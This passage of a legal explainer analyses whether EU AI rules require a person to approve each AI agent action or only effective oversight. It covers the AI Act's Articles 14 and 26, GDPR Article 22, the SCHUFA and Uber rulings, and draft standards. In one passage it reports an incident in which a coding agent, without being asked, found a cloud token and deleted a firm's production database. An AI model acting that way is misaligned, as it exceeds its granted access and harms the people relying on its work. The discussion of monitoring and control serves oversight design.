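# Does AI regulation require a person to approve each action, or only effective oversight? What the laws say and what to ask counsel

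## What "human in the loop" means, and why the wording of the duty matters

"Human in the loop" is the usual name for having a person take part in running an automated system, whether by checking its output, making some of the decisions or giving permission before it acts. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent accidental harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential act; and to machine learning, where the person's reactions help to train the model. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, who work on privacy and emerging technology at the insurance broker Marsh, add in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that some writers mean supervision while a model is being developed and others mean supervision while it is dealing with customers. Two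 managers can therefore agree that a system needs a human in the loop but have different plans in mind.

The ambiguity matters more now that companies use AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as sending messages or making payments, without an instruction for each step. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, distinguishes ordinary generative AI, which responds to queries, from agentic systems, which plan a workflow and execute it. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide how much of its work a person must approve. "A person must approve it", "a person must be able to stop it" and "a person must look at it again on request" sound similar, but a company would need a different system and a different number of staff to comply with each.

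An imaginary company uses one AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices, reject job applicants who do not meet the company's requirements, and lower the credit limits of customers whose finances seem to have worsened. The agent does these things thousands of times a week, and nobody at the company instructs it case by case. Although the same software does all three jobs, the legal duties may differ.

### Four forms of human control

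"Human in the loop", in the strict sense, means synchronous approval: the system waits, and an action takes effect only after a person approves it. A cheque that needs two signatures works this way, because the bank will not pay until the second person has signed. A dialogue box on a screen proves little about whether approval came before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what AI agents can and cannot do, says that when an agent asks for permission after it has already done something irreversible, the exchange "is notification rather than control".

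Monitoring with power to intervene lets the system act without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it or reverse what it did. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has this kind of control. Many writers call it "human on the loop".

Under policy-level control, people decide in advance what a system may do, within which limits, and which cases go to a person. The system then acts alone within those rules. An employer does much the same when it issues payment cards with a monthly ceiling and a list of blocked shops. No manager reviews each purchase, but one above the ceiling fails until someone approves it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, develops a similar idea called "anticipatory oversight" as a complement to oversight that reacts to events.

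In review after the event, a person examines a case after the effect has occurred and has the power to correct it. A driver can trigger such a review by contesting a parking fine from an automatic camera. The organisation can also start one itself, for example by checking a sample of last week's files. In data protection law, a review requested by the person affected by an automated decision is called "human intervention", a term with a narrower meaning than it suggests.

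Organisations mix these forms, and the mixture usually matters more than the label. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists seven points at which a person might come in: setting the goal, approving the plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring, intervening partway through, inspecting the finished product and investigating an incident. The information available to the person and the delay involved differ at each point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the trade-offs between three forms of oversight. Approving each decision is the strongest control but the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring is faster but depends on people staying alert, which becomes harder over time. Setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results, which the same work calls "over the loop", can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals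 late. The work recommends layering the three according to the stakes, with individual approval only above a certain value or where the person affected is vulnerable.

The label "on the loop" can cover six different arrangements. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło divides this kind of monitoring by timing and coverage. The overseer may learn of a case before the output has any effect, at the moment it takes effect (too late to prevent it), or afterwards, and may monitor every case or only selected ones. If the example company promises its customers "human on the loop" monitoring, it might mean that an employee sees every credit reduction before it goes out, or that an employee reviews twenty files on a Friday afternoon.

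### The definitions of 2019

European lawyers often take their vocabulary from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which names three approaches to human oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. An independent expert group appointed by the European Commission published a first draft in December 2018 and, after taking comments, delivered the revised text in March 2019, according to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

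*Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the group's exact wording. Human in the loop is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", though the group immediately added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". Human on the loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design cycle, together with monitoring of its operation. Wojdyło summarises human in command as high-level supervision of the system, with the power to decide when and how to use it.

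By these definitions, being in the loop means being able to intervene in every cycle, so a person who could intervene but lets nearly every cycle pass would seem to qualify. Wojdyło uses the term more strictly, to mean that the process cannot finish without a conscious human act, which is closer to what most people now mean by it. Human on the loop includes work at the design stage, which is nearer to policy-level control than to watching a screen. The three labels of 2019 therefore do not match the four forms above, and a reader who finds one of them in a contract or a policy still has to find out what the person must do, and when.

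The group's remark about "neither possible nor desirable" still holds up, though it was written before today's agents existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* now goes further, calling approval of each action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans, acts and remembers over a long task. That claim is too strong, because Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that repeatedly stop to ask their users for permission, so such agents can clearly be built. It is doubtful, however, that anyone can give those requests real attention for long.

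### An action and a decision about a person

An action is a single thing an agent does, such as making a payment or a tool call (a request to another program to open a file or send a message). A decision about a person settles something for an individual, such as whether she gets a job. The two are easy to confuse because an agent makes its decisions by taking actions.

A single decision to reject an applicant might involve five actions by the example company's agent: opening the CV, comparing it with the job description, recording a score, updating the applicant's file and sending an email. A law that requires a person to take part in the *decision* does not obviously require anyone to approve opening the CV. But approving the email may achieve little if the score already settled the matter. Which step counts as the decision is a legal problem that has come up in data protection law.

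Laws that protect individuals tend to apply their duties to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, which can be called significant decisions. Each law has its own list or test for these. Recruitment and credit approvals are standard examples, and both appear in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Dinstein and Kim make a similar distinction for a customer service chatbot. Periodic checks may be enough when it tells a customer where to find a form, but approving a reimbursement may need a person.

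Two of the example company's three jobs, then, look like decisions about people. Paying a corporate supplier's invoice generally does not, but it still carries serious risk, because an agent can send a very large sum to the wrong account. The rules that address that risk come from other sources, such as financial regulation and the company's duties to its owners.

### Being able to intervene and having to intervene

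A railway can comply with a rule that every train must have an emergency brake even on a day when nobody uses the brake. But if the rule says a guard must signal before every departure, the railway breaks it the first time a guard forgets.

Some duties of human oversight require a person to be present, while others require only that a person be able to override the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of liability and oversight, places Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, in the second group. Wojdyło separates the duty to build a system that people *can* oversee from the duty to actually oversee it. These duties may fall on different companies. For example, a software vendor may supply a working stop button to a customer who assigns nobody to use it.

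The two kinds of duty also require different evidence, and one kind is a poor substitute for the other. If the example company must be *able* to intervene, it has to show that the controls work and that someone has the training, authority and time to use them. If it must intervene in each case, it needs a record of who reviewed each case, what they looked at, and before what point they did so.

A person with the power to intervene may also be too late to use it. The EDPS paper treats oversight during live operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. But if the agent's payments leave within a second of its instruction, a person watching a dashboard can stop the next payment but not the current one. That may satisfy a duty to halt a system that has begun to misbehave, but a duty to prevent each individual harm would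 require more.

### Law, guidance, standards and voluntary frameworks

"Regulators require a human in the loop" is a sentence that can hide four sorts of authority.

Binding law comes from legislatures and courts, and a company that breaks it can face penalties or claims. The law also changes. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so a quotation from the Act as it stood in June can give the wrong date for a duty.

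Guidance records how a regulator reads the law or what it hopes to see. A court can disagree with it, but a company would be unwise to ignore the views of a body that may investigate it. The EDPS paper is more limited, as it concentrates on what makes oversight work in practice and disclaims any aim of legal interpretation. On 30 October 2026 the four UK regulators published the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. A joint statement like this explains duties that come from other sources. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO), has opened a six-week call for evidence on agents to shape both further guidance and a statutory code. A statutory code is based in legislation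 and normally carries more weight than ordinary guidance.

Standards bodies write technical standards, and companies generally choose whether to follow them, but a law can presume that a product which meets a given standard also meets the law. Voluntary frameworks have no such legal backing unless someone gives it to them, for instance by writing them into a contract. The 2019 guidelines, which contain one of the best-known European definitions of "human in the loop", are a voluntary framework. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the expert group's seven principles as "non-binding", distinguishes them from the Act's own requirements, and encourages industry and others to draw on them for voluntary best practices and standards.

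### Approving everything and approving nothing

Suppose the example company's agent handles 3,000 cases a week and a careful look at each takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 150 hours a week, the work of about four full-time employees. If the company instead required approval of every step, and each case had ten steps that took a minute each to check, review would take 500 hours, the work of about thirteen employees. The agent would also sit idle while it waited for each approval. These numbers are invented, but Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who face a stream of approval requests stop paying close attention. The company would have to hire a department to watch an agent it bought to save work, perhaps without gaining much safety.

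Regulators have also been fairly open about the difficulties of requiring no approval at all. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes the UK Financial Conduct Authority's main worry as agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. An agent that misreads a rule about credit limits may make as many bad decisions in a morning as an employee with the same misreading would make in a week. Companies can't expect to blame the software, either. Neely quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

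*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials. Nobody had told the agent to fix the problem, but it searched other files, came across a token that gave access to the firm's cloud hosting account, and deleted the volume where the live production database was stored. An attentive person with a veto over each step could have prevented the deletion, but so could a token without permission to delete production data, which would not have required anyone to watch the agent.

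## The EU AI Act: oversight of high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, meaning that the people assigned to a system can understand, monitor, override and stop it. The Act generally does not require a person to approve an AI system's actions before they take effect. The exception is systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, which require prior human confirmation. The difficult cases are those where a system's actions cannot be undone, because the power to override is of little use to someone who learns of the case too late.

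These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Wojdyło, in his article for In Principle, treats human oversight of all other systems as voluntary under the Act, so a company first has to find out whether its system is high-risk.

### Which of the three tasks are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an assessment by an outside body. In the second, the system is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and only the system's intended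 purpose matters. That purpose is the use the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

The imaginary company from the previous section uses one agent to pay suppliers' invoices, reject job applicants and lower customers' credit limits. Rejecting applicants falls under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers recruitment and selection and expressly includes filtering applications. Lowering an individual's credit limit because her finances seem worse involves evaluating her creditworthiness, which point 5(b) covers. Point 5(b) concerns natural persons, so it would not apply if the customers were companies. The European Commission gives a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets as an example outside it. Annex III does not cover paying invoices.

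The company cannot change these answers by adding a reviewer. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a system for choosing job candidates has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter confirms its choices. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) concludes that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption".

There is, however, an exemption for systems that do minor work. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area escapes the high-risk label if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision and meets one of four conditions:

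- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. It treats sorting school applications by the grade applied for as a procedural task, but not scoring the applicants. Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim counts as preparatory work, but a tool that recommends an outcome plays too large a part in the decision. Human review can be relevant only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

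The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or economic situation. The company's credit agent does this almost by definition. The recruitment agent probably does too, and even if it only checked for a required licence, an automatic rejection would influence the outcome. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

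Under the draft guidelines, the company could not split the recruitment agent into small modules, such as one that opens CVs and another that extracts dates, and claim that most of them are procedural. The guidelines treat components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, and they mention agentic systems by name. Functions that are genuinely separable stay outside that system, which gives the company a reason to run invoice payments as a separate system with its own permissions.

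The company can also become the provider under Article 25 if it takes an agent that was not high-risk and uses it to sift CVs. It would then have to design the oversight as well as carry it out. If a vendor presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, however, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose.

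### What Article 14 requires of the design

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

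Under paragraph 3, the measures depend on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that acts alone therefore needs more oversight than a program that drafts suggestions, though the paragraph does not specify what form that oversight must take. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work) to put in place, or do both. For the credit agent, the provider could build in a queue that holds every large reduction for a day, and the deployer could have an analyst check the queue each morning.

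Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do. The examples on the right are illustrations and have no official status.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it might mean for the credit agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The analyst knows that the agent judges irregular income poorly, and gets an alert when reductions triple in a day |
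| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | Training includes cases that the agent got wrong |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which data led to the reduction |
| (d) Decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", or disregard, override or reverse its output | The analyst can take a customer out of automatic treatment, or restore a limit |
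| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | One control stops all further reductions and leaves no account half-processed |

Providers must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". According to Wojdyło, proportionality determines how intense the oversight must be, so a low-risk system might need only periodic checks, while appropriateness means fitting the measures to the kind of system. He warns against using appropriateness as an excuse to drop a measure entirely. If a system is too fast to oversee, he thinks the provider should change it, even if that makes it somewhat slower.

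Under Recital 73 of the preamble, a system should also have, where appropriate, operational constraints that it cannot override and that keep it responsive to its human operator. It should also have a mechanism that helps the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties on their own. Still, the reference to constraints gives policy-level control a clear place in the Act's idea of oversight. Suitable constraints would include a cap on credit reductions that the agent cannot change and the restricted access token that PocketOS lacked.

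Paragraph 5 sets a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. A venue that lawfully used such a system to look for banned visitors could not turn someone away because of a match that only one guard had confirmed. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover checks that a person is who she claims to be, such as comparing a traveller's face with her passport photograph.

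### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook. An analyst who spots a wrong credit reduction but has to wait two days for a manager's permission to reverse it has little authority. The deployer must also monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, also lists suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise as one of the deployer's duties.

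Article 26 does not expressly state that deployers must oversee their high-risk systems, which Wojdyło calls an essential defect. Read literally, the article specifies who should carry out oversight but not whether oversight is required, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A deployer could therefore argue that oversight is optional.

Wojdyło rejects the argument, for reasons that seem convincing. The instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, so a deployer that follows the instructions must apply those measures. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights and to describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The Act's preamble also treats human oversight as necessary to reduce the risks of these systems. A deployer that bought a recruitment system and assigned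 nobody to oversee it would take a considerable legal risk.

If the provider's instructions call for a recruiter to confirm every rejection before it goes out, Article 26 requires the deployer to do so, even though Article 14 contains no general rule requiring approval of each action. A company should therefore read both the Act and the provider's instructions to find out which actions a person must approve.

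### Whether each action needs approval

The wording of Article 14 favours the view that there is no general duty for a person to approve each action. Paragraph 4 concerns what overseers are *enabled* to do, and a person can have an ability without using it in every case. Paragraph 3 lets oversight measures vary with risk and context, which suggests that the Article does not impose one method on every system.

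Paragraph 5 is even better evidence that the Act does not require a person to approve each action beforehand. If every high-risk system already needed that approval, there would be little reason to write a special rule against acting on unconfirmed biometric matches. The words "in addition" introduce the whole verification requirement, and nothing earlier in the article mentions a first reviewer, so the rule does not read as adding a second reviewer to one who is always required.

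Wojdyło also concludes that the Act imposes no general duty to put a human in the loop. He finds one other provision that effectively requires it, the ban in Article 5(1)(d) on certain predictions that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment, so in practice a person has to take part. He adds that a provider may decide that a particular system's risks make prior approval the only adequate measure.

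The opposing argument starts from paragraph 4(d), under which the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output. The overseer cannot exercise that ability if the action is over, with permanent effects, before anyone can know of it.

Wojdyło gives the example of an AI system that watches several thousand students sitting an exam and automatically removes anyone it flags for cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, and an apology afterwards cannot restore it. Wojdyło believes that the overseer must learn of each proposed removal early enough to examine it and decide whether it should go ahead.

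He bases this on his reading of paragraph 4(d). If it required every output to be reversible, it would ban a large class of high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure and medicine, and he doubts that it means this. He therefore treats the abilities in the paragraph as alternatives. If people can reverse an output, it may be enough to review selected cases later, such as those that the affected people contest, and he recommends testing some uncontested cases too. If nobody can reverse it, the only ability left is to decide against using the system, which a person can do only before the effect occurs. For such systems he wants advance oversight of every case.

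This is one lawyer's interpretation, which he presents as one of several possible. He admits that advance oversight may be very difficult for systems that run critical infrastructure. A provider could also reply that a "situation" need not be a single output. For example, the deployer might decide in advance not to use the examination system for students with a medical condition that affects their movements, which would also be a decision not to use it in a particular situation. This reply has some force, but it does not help a student whom the system wrongly removes for an unforeseen reason. No court ruling settles the point, and a company whose system takes irreversible decisions about people would have a weak legal position if nobody could learn of a decision in time to stop it.

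The example company can often avoid the problem by delaying the effect of a decision. Its recruitment agent could mark applicants for rejection but hold the emails until the shortlist closes, while a recruiter reviews the list and reinstates anyone who should stay in the running. A rejection is easy to reverse during that time, but practically permanent once someone else has signed the contract. Credit limits are less clear, because an analyst can restore a limit in a minute but cannot undo the embarrassment of a payment that failed at a hotel desk. Notifying the customer shortly before lowering the limit would prevent much of that. EU data protection law has its own rule on automated decisions, and a design that meets Article 14 may still break it.

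Human review also matters under Article 50(4), a transparency rule that applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A deployer, such as a newspaper, that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Adding a reviewer does not exempt the company with the recruitment agent in this way, because its system remains high-risk and the duties that follow still apply.

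### How much evidence each action needs

A company that does not have to approve every action may still have to show later that its oversight worked. Members of Futurium, an online platform of the European Commission, disagree about how detailed that evidence must be. Their posts do not represent the Commission's views.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post, argues that every consequential action needs a recorded decision, with a reason, to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person, and that a dashboard of monthly averages would not be enough. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each operation looks harmless when an evaluator tests it separately, but in sequence the three form a familiar pattern of data theft, which only a person or system that inspects the stream of actions will notice.

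This is less demanding than it sounds, because software would make most of those decisions. Neither Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post in the comments, nor Remy Wehrung, its main critic, wants a person to approve everything. Sirkkavaara describes a system that scores every action and sends only the riskiest few to human reviewers, much as banks do when they look for fraud. Wehrung also uses banking as an example, noting that nobody there reviews every keystroke employees make. He would rather ask why the company gave one agent permission to read, export and delete data. He worries about a permanent requirement for prior authorisation but accepts that evidence from live operation is necessary.

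The post's interpretation goes beyond the text of the law. Article 14 does not mention a recorded decision for each action. The post derives this requirement by combining Article 14 with the articles on risk management, logging and transparency, but a duty to log events automatically (Article 12) is not the same as a duty to record a reasoned decision about each event. The post also promotes an open-source tool that produces such records, so its legal claims warrant some caution.

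Wojdyło partly supports the opposite view, that aggregate oversight can suffice. He describes a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer never reviews individual decisions and checks only that the results stay within a defined level of parity. He thinks this might satisfy paragraph 4(e), the power to stop the system, because a person who knows the general trends can tell when to halt it. He does not think it can satisfy paragraph 4(d) where the outputs are irreversible.

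Aggregate figures alone are not enough to correct mistakes, even when decisions are reversible. They may show that the recruitment agent rejects too many applicants over fifty, but to put that right, a recruiter needs a record of each rejection and the data behind it so she can find the people concerned. The Act probably does not require a reasoned decision for every tool call, but a company will struggle to exercise the power to reverse decisions without a usable record of every *decision about a person*.

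A record of approval can also be poor evidence of oversight. Thokozile Phiri illustrates this in another Futurium post, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, with a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later the hospital can probably show that she overrode it, but may not be able to show what was on her screen, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether she could still have intervened at that moment. Royce Priem replies that some of these facts exist only when the decision takes place, so the system has to record them then. A log with only a name, a time and the word "approved" lacks the same information.

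Regulators will also have to decide how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight works. Checklists are simple to apply, but an organisation could meet every item and still fail to reduce the risks. The paper also points out that one could always add another requirement about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

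### The Spanish guideline

Of the official documents, the guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) goes furthest towards recommending that a person approve each action. AESIA describes human-in-the-loop control as human intervention in every action, and calls it the level "usually recommended" for high-risk uses, even where the volume of actions is high. It considers human-on-the-loop control "not particularly recommended", because an error might have effects on fundamental rights that are hard to reverse.

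The agency's definitions partly explain this result. It uses "on the loop" for intervention after the event, and leaves out the person who watches a live system and can step in. The agency therefore mainly warns against letting a system act and correcting it later, and gives less guidance on a system that holds its output for a day while a person reviews it.

Both of the guideline's worked examples also suit prior approval. In one, a doctor validates each insulin dose before the patient receives it. In the other, a public official sets the amount of aid for each family one by one, a task the guideline says does not need to be done immediately. Neither example involves the volume or speed of an agent that handles thousands of cases a week, and the guideline says that intervening in every action is often impossible.

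Some of AESIA's practical advice is useful under any form of control. It recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and a record of what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. It also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment. In one such test, the system would propose an unsuitable insulin dose to check whether the doctor notices. A company would learn more about its oversight from this kind of test than from a signed statement that its staff know about automation bias.

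The guideline, dated 10 December 2025, is not legally binding. The agency developed it through Spain's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which authorities help companies try out compliance, and planned to update it after the amendment of the AI Act. A company that operates in Spain and decides against prior approval for a high-risk system should write down its reasons, since the agency that gave this advice may ask for them.

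### Commission guidelines and draft standards

The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, but they cover only which systems are high-risk, so they will not settle what paragraph 4(d) requires. The Commission describes them as non-binding, leaves the final interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice, and promises further guidelines on the requirements themselves. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

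Technical standards may give more detail on human oversight. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. There is now a draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The page for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public enquiry as 7 October.

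The draft's table of contents names three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Approval before each action is not among them. A clause headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" appears only in the part on remote biometric identification, which matches the reading of Article 14 as strict for those systems and flexible for others. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters at least expect such cases to exist. But DIN lists separate clauses on how an overseer can disregard, override and reverse an output. If the final standard required all three functions of every system, Wojdyło's reading of them as alternatives would be harder to defend.

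The draft is not yet a sound basis for a compliance case. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft of another part of the same standard, carries a warning that it may change without notice. (The Spanish guideline still cites that part for human oversight, which has since moved to Part 3.) The standard on quality management, EN 18286, has completed the process, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. But that standard covers how a provider runs its organisation and does not replace a standard on oversight. The way these standards are developed has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for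 more openness.

### Dates and penalties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The human oversight duties did not change, and the transparency duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products under Annex I.

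The example company's recruitment and credit agents therefore do not have to meet Articles 14 and 26 until December 2027. A system in use before the duties begin may be exempt from them for longer, because the Act's transitional rule covers older systems only if their design changes significantly. The Commission's May draft still used the old starting date, 2 August 2026, as the cut-off for that rule, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check the amended text. Agents change often, and a company that replaces the underlying model every few months may find it hard to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

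Under Article 99, providers and deployers that breach their duties or Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower figure. Authorities can also penalise a provider that labels a system as not high-risk to avoid the rules. Under Article 79, the national market surveillance authority can order a system's withdrawal from the market if it does not comply with the Act and presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

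## EU data protection law: when a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs automated decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act. A company can comply by having a person take a real part in every significant decision, which keeps those decisions outside the article. Alternatively, it can let the system decide alone if one of three exceptions covers the decision and the required safeguards are in place.

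### Article 22 step by step

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ending someone's contract, for example, has a legal effect. The article does not apply if there is no decision, if the decision is not based solely on automated processing, or if its effects are not serious enough. Recital 71 gives as examples of covered decisions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

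In its 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, although the text calls it a "right". The prohibition applies even if the person never objects, so a company needs an exception before its system takes the first decision.

Paragraph 2 contains the exceptions:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the company.
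- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- **Consent:** the person has given explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If the company instead relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Paragraph 4 forbids basing these decisions on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or trade union membership, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

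Where an exception applies, the GDPR allows significant decisions that no person has approved. A person has to intervene only afterwards, and only for those who ask. If 3,000 people receive an automated decision and twelve object, paragraph 3 requires a person to review only those twelve cases. The company must still keep its data accurate and treat people fairly, which is hard to do without checking some of the other cases.

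### How much the person has to do

To stay outside Article 22, a company has to show that its reviewers really take part in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities explained what they expect in guidelines revised in February 2018 and later endorsed by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together. Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies whatever profile the system produces, she has no influence on the result and the decision is still solely automated. The decision is not solely automated if she treats the output as a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding.

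On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how this had happened, and their right to some of that information depended on whether the decisions were solely automated. Uber said that employees on a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. In the Ola case, the court also found automated decision-making in the use of drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, and ordered the company to explain how these worked.

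The Uber ruling shows why evidence of human involvement matters. Uber had people in the process but lost on this point because it could not prove what they contributed.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance for consultation in March 2025. It uses "meaningful human intervention" to mean a person's part in the decision itself, not the later review under paragraph 3. The guidance groups its questions under four headings. For the example company's analyst, these would cover whether she has enough time and may depart from the recommendation (people), whether her screen shows the facts behind it (technology and design), whether she sees the case early enough (process), and whether anyone checks that the arrangement works (governance).

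### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In SCHUFA (C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked the agency for information about the score and for the deletion of data she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the lenders took the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22.

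The Court of Justice held that the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

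The judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and it does not make every score a decision. A lender that treats the score as one of several factors, and often lends to people with poor scores, is in a different position from the lenders the Wiesbaden court described.

### Where the decision falls in a chain of agent steps

Suppose the example company's credit agent works in five steps:

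1. It reads a customer's transactions for the last six months.
2. It estimates the probability that she will miss a payment.
3. It puts her on a list if the probability is above 20%.
4. It writes a summary that recommends a lower limit.
5. It lowers the limit once an analyst clicks "confirm".

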